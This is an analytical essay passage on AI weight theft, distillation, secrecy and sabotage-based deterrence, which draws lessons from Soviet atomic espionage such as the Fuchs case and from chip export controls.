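The theft would still have been worthwhile. If the follower had started a year behind and stolen nothing, the gap would have grown to 15.6 months by the end of the first year. With the theft, the follower would take 40 months to fall a full year behind again.

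A second follower might steal nothing and instead distill every new model the leader releases, always staying three months behind. The thief starts ahead of this company but falls behind it after ten months. In the long run, a steady supply of outputs can be worth more than a single theft of weights, even though the weights are far more valuable on the day of the theft. Soviet intelligence also suffered when its supply from Fuchs ended. He was in prison by the time he could have corrected his papers on the hydrogen bomb.

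Distillers can collect a model's outputs only while its developer sells access to it. A company can stop distillation of its best model by keeping the model for its own use, but it would give up the income from selling access. It would still have to guard the weights and methods, because spies do not have to wait for a release. Soviet intelligence knew about the first American atomic test before it took place.

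In the example, if the leader stopped releasing models and the second follower also slowed to 70 percent of its pace, the three-month lag would grow to 6.6 months in a year.

### Arguments for secrecy

Some advocates of much stricter security think the example leaves out the most important case. If a stolen model could do AI research, the thief could set thousands of copies to work on its successor. The thief would then progress faster as well as start from a more advanced point, and the leader might never regain its lead. On this view, the weights of most current models matter fairly little, but companies must learn to protect weights long before they build a model that can automate research, because adequate security takes years to develop. Methods need protection even sooner, because engineers are already developing the ones such a model will use.

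The main weakness of this argument is that automated researchers also need chips, to run on and to test their ideas. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies and experiments. How much this matters depends on whether AI research is limited more by ideas or by computing power, which is still in dispute.

Advocates of secrecy also expected the gap between leaders and followers to widen once the leading companies stopped publishing their methods. The gap between public models has stayed at a few months. Advocates could reply that the methods leaked anyway, that distillation made up for the missing methods, or that the companies have much better models they have not released. All of these are possible, but each makes the forecast hard to test.

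Secrecy slows the leader down, as it did the designers at KB-11, but a leader could accept some delay. If security measures slowed it by 10 percent, it would lose 1.2 months of progress a year. A company with a one-year lead could lose much more than that to a theft.

Whether the measures would work is less certain. A company might limit each important method to the few dozen people who need it and watch them closely. Such limits probably restricted what Greenglass and Seborer could learn at Los Alamos, but they would not have stopped Fuchs, because his work gave him good reason to know almost everything he passed on.

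### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect a country that tries to dominate the world through AI to provoke its rivals into sabotaging the project, by anything from a cyberattack on a training run to an air strike on a data center. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the fear of sabotage could keep every country from trying.

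In this scheme, governments would need spies to find out whether a rival was making a bid for dominance, so some spying would help keep the peace. Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect model weights mainly to keep them from terrorists and other "rogue actors." They also compare AI chips with uranium and want governments to track where the chips are.

The Soviet cases suggest several difficulties. Deterrence requires noticing a rival's progress in time, but the first Soviet atomic test came years before the CIA expected it. A large data center is easier to see than a bomb laboratory, but outsiders cannot tell by looking at it what its owners are training. Sabotage may also be hard to carry out in time. The Western plan to spoil Soviet uranium with boron took so long that the Soviet Union tested its bomb first. An attack on a data center also does not erase stolen weights, since the thief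 can keep copies elsewhere.

Limits on chip sales have one advantage over Groves's attempt to corner the world's uranium supply. His attempt failed because geologists could find more uranium, whereas a country that loses access to advanced chips has to learn to make them, which is much harder. But chips are small and easy to smuggle, and distillation reduces the number a follower needs. In November 2026 Washington announced further limits on selling advanced chips to China, and Reuters reported that distillation could weaken their effect. Atomic espionage could weaken the uranium-buying campaign in a similar way, because stolen information can help a rival make better use of the materials it has.

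### What atomic spying suggests about AI

Some people also argue from the history of atomic spying that the value of espionage depends on what makes AI better. If progress comes from a few new ideas, a spy could pass them on in a short report, like the warning about the plutonium gun, but there is less to steal if it comes mostly from using more chips and data. Spies also have trouble conveying tacit knowledge, such as a good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying.

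This reasoning applies to methods but not to weights. If progress comes mainly from spending more on computing, the weights contain the results of that spending, which makes them more valuable to steal. A model that cost a billion dollars to train could be stolen on one portable drive. The atomic spies had no such opportunity, because they couldn't send the plutonium from the Hanford reactors to Moscow as a document.

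A related argument is that controls on information and on materials support each other, as controls on AI methods and chips may well do. In one version, the West's control of good uranium ore might have delayed the Soviet bomb for longer if spies had not revealed the plutonium design, which supposedly suited poor ore better. This is a bad example because poor ore did not favor plutonium, but the general argument does not depend on it.

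The safety argument against espionage is that it shortens the leader's lead. A company that is a year ahead can spend several months testing a dangerous model without losing its lead, while one that is only a month ahead may feel it cannot. Theft also makes competitors more hostile to each other, so people worried about safety have a reason to oppose it whichever company or country they prefer. But a leader may use its extra time to get further ahead rather than to improve safety.

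Tighter secrecy could also make AI less safe by preventing outside researchers from examining the models. Harsh security rules might drive out the employees most likely to object to a reckless decision. But such employees can also be a security risk. Fuchs and Hall volunteered to spy because they believed it was right. Hendrycks and colleagues list ideological leaks among the problems that technical measures alone cannot solve. An engineer who believes that powerful AI should belong to everyone might leak a model's weights without being recruited by a foreign government.
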